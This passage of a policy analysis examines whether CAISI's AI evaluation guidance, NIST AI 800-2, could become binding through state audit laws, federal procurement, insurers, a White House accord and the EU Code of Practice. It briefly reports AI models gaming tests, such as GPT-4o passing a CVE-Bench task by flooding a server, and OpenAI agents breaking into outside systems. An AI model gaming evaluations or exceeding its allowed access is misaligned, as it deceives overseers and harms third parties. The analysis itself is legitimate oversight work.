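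The 8 November article went further than the *Journal* had and said the centre had stopped publishing its research. That is too broad if research includes guidance, because the incident practices had come out three weeks earlier. It fits the model assessments much better, which Congress had begun asking about in August.

The White House has not explained the halt. In June, its spokeswoman Liz Huston told the *Journal* that the entire administration was working closely together and that Cairncross was doing excellent work. In November, the White House didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre, but pointed to the president's new Super Intelligence Force and to a report on risks that he had commissioned from his science advisers. The White House did not deny in either reply that CAISI had stopped publishing assessments.

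Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. Both could be right, since CAISI might use extra funding to run more tests but still publish fewer of the results.

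Political control threatens CAISI's assessments of models more than its advice on method. Anyone can run a short simulation to confirm the warning that choosing a prompt on the test items inflates the score. But if CAISI announced that an unreleased American model was safe, outsiders would have to trust that nobody had softened the conclusion. Foreign institutes can therefore keep using NIST AI 800-2 even if they come to doubt CAISI's judgements about particular models.

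The guidance would still be worse if CAISI lost its role in testing. CAISI's advice on cheating came from reading its own transcripts, and its incident practices draw on its experience of testing frontier models securely. In June, the White House issued a national security memo whose section on AI threats mentions security officials but not CAISI. If those officials take over the tests of the most capable models, CAISI could continue to write guidance but would have less recent experience to base it on.

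## Does any law or contract require the guidance to be followed?

Neither the main American laws on advanced AI nor the federal government's draft contract clause for AI requires evaluators to follow NIST AI 800-2. But several of these texts refer in general terms to standards or best practices, and those references could give CAISI's guidance some legal force.

### How voluntary guidance becomes binding

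Voluntary guidance can become binding without its authors changing a word:

- A buyer writes it into a contract.
- A legislature cites it in a statute, or a regulator accepts it as a way to comply.
- Auditors use it as the yardstick for judging a company.
- A standards body turns it into a formal standard, which contracts and laws then cite.
- A court treats it as evidence of reasonable care, or an insurer makes it a condition of cover.

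NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is a good precedent for how guidance can gain legal force. NIST published it in 2014 as voluntary advice for operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids. In May 2017, Executive Order 13800 required federal agencies to use it. In 2018, Ohio passed a law that gives businesses a defence against data-breach lawsuits if their security programme reasonably conforms to NIST's framework or another on the law's list. Ohio businesses don't have to adopt any of these frameworks, but they need one to use the defence.

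### Federal procurement

The General Services Administration (GSA) buys technology for much of the federal government. On 18 March 2026, it announced an agreement with CAISI to support USAi, a platform where agencies can try out AI models. *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation* (Smith, 2026) lists what CAISI will help provide, including guidelines for assessing a system before deployment and tools for measuring its performance afterwards. FedScoop reports that CAISI will also help GSA select and interpret benchmarks, and that the two plan "guidelines and checklists" for other agencies to adopt.

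A checklist could lead companies to follow CAISI's advice even where no regulation requires it. For example, if purchasing officers used one to ask every bidder for the number of trials and the confidence interval behind each score, a bidder who couldn't supply them might lose the sale. However, the agreement doesn't oblige other agencies to use the checklists.

GSA had published a draft contract clause for AI systems earlier the same month. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have contractors supply documentation consistent with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a general guide to managing the risks of AI. It doesn't mention CAISI or NIST AI 800-2, which had come out five weeks before. It sets its own terms for testing:

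- The government could test the system at any time with its own benchmarks, for qualities such as truthfulness, safety and bias. The contractor would have to provide an interface for automated tests.
- The government would not have to disclose its benchmarks, data or methods.
- The contractor would make a reasonable effort to provide access to a new version before withdrawing the old one, for at least 30 days if the change was major and 15 if it was minor.
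- If the contractor found that a change had materially increased bias or weakened safeguards, it would have seven days to notify the government and describe how it had evaluated the change.

The overlap between versions would partly address The Box Commons' complaint that CAISI doesn't say when to repeat a test. Before it had to switch, an agency could run the same benchmark on both versions and see what changed.

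GSA could suspend a system over its performance, and a contractor who suspected that the answer key was wrong would have no right to see the questions. GSA could still disclose the protocol and the number of trials, as practice 3.2 recommends.

On 17 June, GSA replaced the draft with a narrower one. The clause now concerns the protection of data in large language models, according to its new title, which is quoted in Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes several concessions to contractors, including an exception for trade secrets in the documentation they must supply. The clause was still a proposal on 20 July, when *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) advised contractors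 about it. CAISI is therefore more likely to influence federal buyers through its work with GSA than through the clause.

### State laws on frontier AI

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on frontier models, which they define as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They place the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. California has also passed two laws about the people who audit AI.

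| Law | Main dates | What it does | Who chooses the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Requires a published risk framework and transparency reports | The developer |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | The developer |
| Illinois SB 315 | In force from 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | Adds a yearly independent audit | The developer chooses its tests; the auditor follows accepted auditing standards |
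| California SB 813 | State criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Lets the state designate expert verification organisations | Each organisation proposes its own |
| California AB 1405 | Registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 | Regulates auditors who check compliance with state law | The auditor, following recognised standards where they exist |

In all three states, a large developer must publish a *frontier AI framework*, which explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices. A developer could cite NIST AI 800-2 here, but it could also cite something else.

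If a developer commits to CAISI's guidance, the commitment may become enforceable, because developers must comply with the frameworks they publish. For example, a developer might promise to keep its tuning items separate from its test items, as the International Network recommends, and then tune on the test items anyway. In Illinois, the attorney general could then seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For any company large enough to be covered, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue, so the publicity might hurt more than the fine. The rule also gives developers a reason to make vague commitments, because a promise to "take account of" NIST's guidance is hard to break.

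The three states also let developers comply through a federal standard that the state has designated as substantially equivalent. That standard can be a federal "guidance document" as well as a law or regulation, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). NIST AI 800-2 is a guidance document, but it covers running benchmarks and doesn't require developers to report incidents or manage catastrophic risk. CAISI's October practices on control incidents come closer on reporting, but reporting to CAISI is voluntary. Illinois adds a condition that the federal standard must require audits at least as rigorous as the state's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). No CAISI guidance requires such audits.

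A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly takes a more direct route. It would accept a developer's agreement with a federal agency, under certain conditions, or the developer's commitment to the European Union's AI safety requirements. Such a provision could make CAISI's testing agreements legally useful to developers, even if the state never cited CAISI's written guidance.

### What the Illinois auditors will check

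Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The law leaves auditors to work out which practices these are.

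The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and whether its internal controls work, which is different from evaluating a model. If a developer promises in its framework to run a hacking test before each release, an auditor can confirm that the test took place without deciding whether the token budget was large enough. If the auditor also judged the quality of the test, the nine practices in NIST AI 800-2 could serve as a checklist.

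The law gives auditors better access than most outside evaluators have. Latham & Watkins says that developers must show auditors all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, but may require them to read it on the premises and forbid copying or note-taking. The auditor's report must describe the audit's methodology and the information reviewed, and the developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving it. Readers can therefore see whether the auditor used CAISI's guidance, unless the developer redacts that part.

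There may be few suitable auditors by 2028. Latham & Watkins expects that traditional auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or enough independence. Inexperienced auditors have a particular reason to use published guidance, because they don't have to invent criteria and can cite the guidance if the developer disputes a finding.

### California's rules for auditors

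Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 requires registered auditors to submit a written procedure listing any standards they apply, and names NIST and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) as examples of bodies that publish them (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). An auditor who used only ISO standards would also satisfy this requirement.

Another provision, which may matter more, requires auditors to follow "widely recognized industry standards" that suit the system, but only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". NIST AI 800-2 is arguably widely recognized, since the ten members of the International Network based a guide on it. But it is a draft, a government agency wrote it, and it covers automated benchmarks rather than internal controls. An auditor could reasonably decide that it doesn't qualify, at least until CAISI publishes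 a final version.

Some of AB 1405's other requirements resemble CAISI's advice, so auditors must do similar things even if they haven't read it. Auditors must explain the basis for any claim that their protocols are accurate, reliable or valid. Their reports must state what they didn't assess and where they lacked evidence or access, which is similar to practice 3.3's advice to qualify claims.

The law covers only audits of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, so METR could measure a model's time horizon without registering. But if METR had materially designed part of a developer's safety testing, it could not carry out a covered audit of that part, because auditors may not evaluate their own work.

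SB 813 creates a category of *independent verification organisations*, which the state will designate for their expertise in assessing AI risks. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applicants must propose the benchmarks, metrics and methods they intend to use. When the state writes its criteria, it must consider existing standards and guidelines from government agencies, standards bodies, auditors and AI companies. That includes CAISI's guidance, though the bill doesn't name it or give it priority over a company's own guidelines.

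An earlier version of the bill would have given the state more control over methods. A bill analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes assessments under an "advanced safety standard", a term that the final law omits. The state will now mainly judge whether an organisation is competent and independent. It must also set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies to help identify standards, so CAISI's practices could still enter the state's criteria later.

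SB 813 doesn't require any developer to hire one of these organisations, but MLex (2026) regards the two California laws as a first step towards audit requirements. If California later makes audits compulsory, it will already have a register of auditors and criteria for judging them.

### Courts and insurers

SB 813 gives developers one reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit performed under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. For example, if an injured patient sued a hospital's AI supplier, the supplier could show that its product had been audited against such a standard, and the patient could reply that the audit didn't cover the fault that caused the injury. Under SB 813, failing to comply with a standard doesn't create liability by itself. Ohio's cybersecurity law offers more protection,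 because conforming to a listed framework can provide a full defence to some claims.

Courts can consider technical guidance even when no statute requires it. In a negligence case, the question is usually whether the defendant took reasonable care, and published guidance helps to show what careful organisations do. A draft is weaker evidence than a final text, particularly where CAISI labels a practice as emerging. Separately, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceptively advertises its tests as following NIST AI 800-2.

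Insurers have more freedom than courts, since they can refuse cover or charge more for it. An insurer could require an evaluation that follows all nine practices, and a new one after each major update, which would make following the guidance a contract term. The insurer would also need staff who could tell whether the evaluation report was any good.

### The White House accord and federal orders

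Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes its main elements as internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026), but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

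The accord and the Illinois law both provide for outside scrutiny, but a developer that skipped its audit under the accord would not be fined. The accord also lets companies largely decide what counts as scrutiny. OpenAI, for instance, includes its agreements with four outside organisations, which have their own ways of testing. If the White House wanted the accord to spread CAISI's practices, it could ask auditors to report which of the nine a developer had followed. Even then, the accord would probably not qualify as equivalent to the Illinois law, because the state wants a federal standard that makes audits compulsory.

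President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models, which could give a federal tester earlier access to them. The September order on "Super Intelligence" changed the government's terminology but did not make CAISI's guidance compulsory.

The administration has been much firmer in opposing state regulation. A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the state rules stand unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down. If Congress did override them, their provisions on standards and audits could disappear unless the new federal law included its own.

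Some of the companies concerned want national rules. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI endorsed the three similar state laws as the foundation of a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". Reuters reports that OpenAI went further in September and called for mandatory national safety regulation. A large developer has commercial reasons to prefer one national set of rules to separate rules in each state, and it can afford compliance costs that might burden a smaller competitor.

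### NIST's route to a formal standard

NIST's "zero draft" project could eventually produce something that laws and contracts can cite more easily than CAISI's guidance. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) sets out the route:

1. NIST writes a draft with public comments and submits it to INCITS/AI, the private-sector committee that represents the United States in international work on AI standards.
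2. INCITS/AI decides whether to propose it to SC 42, the international subcommittee that develops AI standards for ISO and its partner body, the IEC.
3. If SC 42 accepts the proposal, its members negotiate the text until they reach consensus.

NIST expects to have no more influence over the result than an ordinary contributor. The final standard could therefore differ substantially from the draft, or the committees could reject the proposal.

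The project won't turn the nine practices into rules even if it succeeds. NIST plans a general framework without detailed technical requirements because it thinks the field is developing too quickly for them. Like CAISI's guidance, the outline promotes honest reporting. Evaluators would explain what they could and couldn't measure, how uncertain and generalisable the results are, and why they made their main choices. The outline also treats results as time-bound and says some plans may need regular re-evaluation.

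A standard this general would be easy to cite but would settle few disputes about method. If a contract required it, a supplier would have to justify its token budget, but the parties could still disagree about whether 2.5 million tokens were enough.

NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST AI 200-2, 2026) is even less suited to use as a legal requirement, because each organisation that follows it designs its own assessment around the concepts it wants to measure. Two hospitals could both follow it and produce tests whose scores can't be compared. An auditor could check that each hospital had followed the framework's four stages, but would need other criteria to judge whether its tests were adequate.

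### The EU Code of Practice

American developers face stricter obligations in Europe. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Providers can show that they comply by following the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

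Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign still has to comply with the Act. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine in Illinois is much lower, at $1 million for a first violation.

Appendix 3 of the code's safety chapter asks for rigorous evaluations with three qualities, all of which have a counterpart in CAISI's work:

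| EU term | Meaning | Closest advice from CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | Flaws in the test don't explain the result | Debugging (practice 2.4) and the research on cheating |
| External validity | The result is a good guide to behaviour outside the test | Designing the protocol (practice 2.1) |
| Reproducibility | Others get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions | Sharing details and data (practice 3.2) |

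In CAISI's review of CVE-Bench, GPT-4o passed a task by flooding a server with data. The result lacked internal validity because the scoring software had rewarded the wrong thing. Even if CAISI had repaired the scoring, the test could still have lacked external validity, since one deliberately vulnerable server may not resemble a real company's network. Other evaluators could reproduce the result only if they knew CAISI's instructions and its rules on internet access.

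The code covers more types of test than CAISI's draft, NIST AI 800-2. It also requires developers to elicit a model's capabilities thoroughly enough to match what realistic attackers could achieve, whereas the draft lists performance optimization as one principle to balance against cost and comparability. But the code gives less practical instruction, so a developer could use the draft to work out how to meet it. European law might then give the draft more influence over American developers than any American law does, even though the code doesn't require them to use it.

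Most of the evidence would remain private. Developers report to the Commission's AI Office, which can demand details that the public never sees. A developer could therefore satisfy the AI Office without publishing the settings that Reuel and colleagues found missing.

### Whether the guidance should stay voluntary

The best argument for voluntary guidance is that evaluation is a young science. If a legislature had named SWE-bench Verified as the required coding test in 2024, developers would have had to keep using it after OpenAI found faulty checks in it. A legal limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt would also have become outdated, because newer models can do much more with larger budgets. CAISI can revise a document much faster than most legislatures can amend a law.

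Laws can also require audits before anyone knows how to do them well. Citizen Portal reports that Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" because the field lacked objective standards, and warned that a registry could encourage audits of questionable quality. BSA, a software industry group, pointed California legislators to NIST's voluntary risk framework as a basis for companies' own programmes. Strict rules on method would also be hardest on small third-party evaluators.

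The argument for binding rules is that without them, a developer can follow the practices that make its model look good and skip the rest, and its customers often can't tell. Competition makes this worse, since a careful developer may publish lower scores than a rival that tuned its model on the test items. MLex connects California's laws to OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had broken into outside systems, which made policymakers less willing to let companies evaluate their own models. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, says in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that Washington is "unable or unwilling" to assess the risks. Newsom, quoted in MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026), called for robust national regulation when he signed the bills.

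Waiting for mature standards could also mean waiting indefinitely, because auditors have little reason to agree on methods while hardly anyone has to buy an audit. Illinois gives developers and auditors about 18 months from the law's signing before audits are required, and AB 1405 requires auditors to follow recognised standards only where suitable ones exist. Both provisions partly address the Chamber's objection, though some early audits will probably be poor.

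Lawmakers could require some of the nine practices and leave others voluntary. Details such as the model version, the number of trials, the token limit and whether safeguards were on are easy to report, and evaluators will need them however the science develops. A law could require developers to disclose these details for any result they use to justify a release. Evaluators can still reasonably disagree about how to split the test items, which statistical model to fit and how much elicitation to do, so voluntary guidance suits those choices better.
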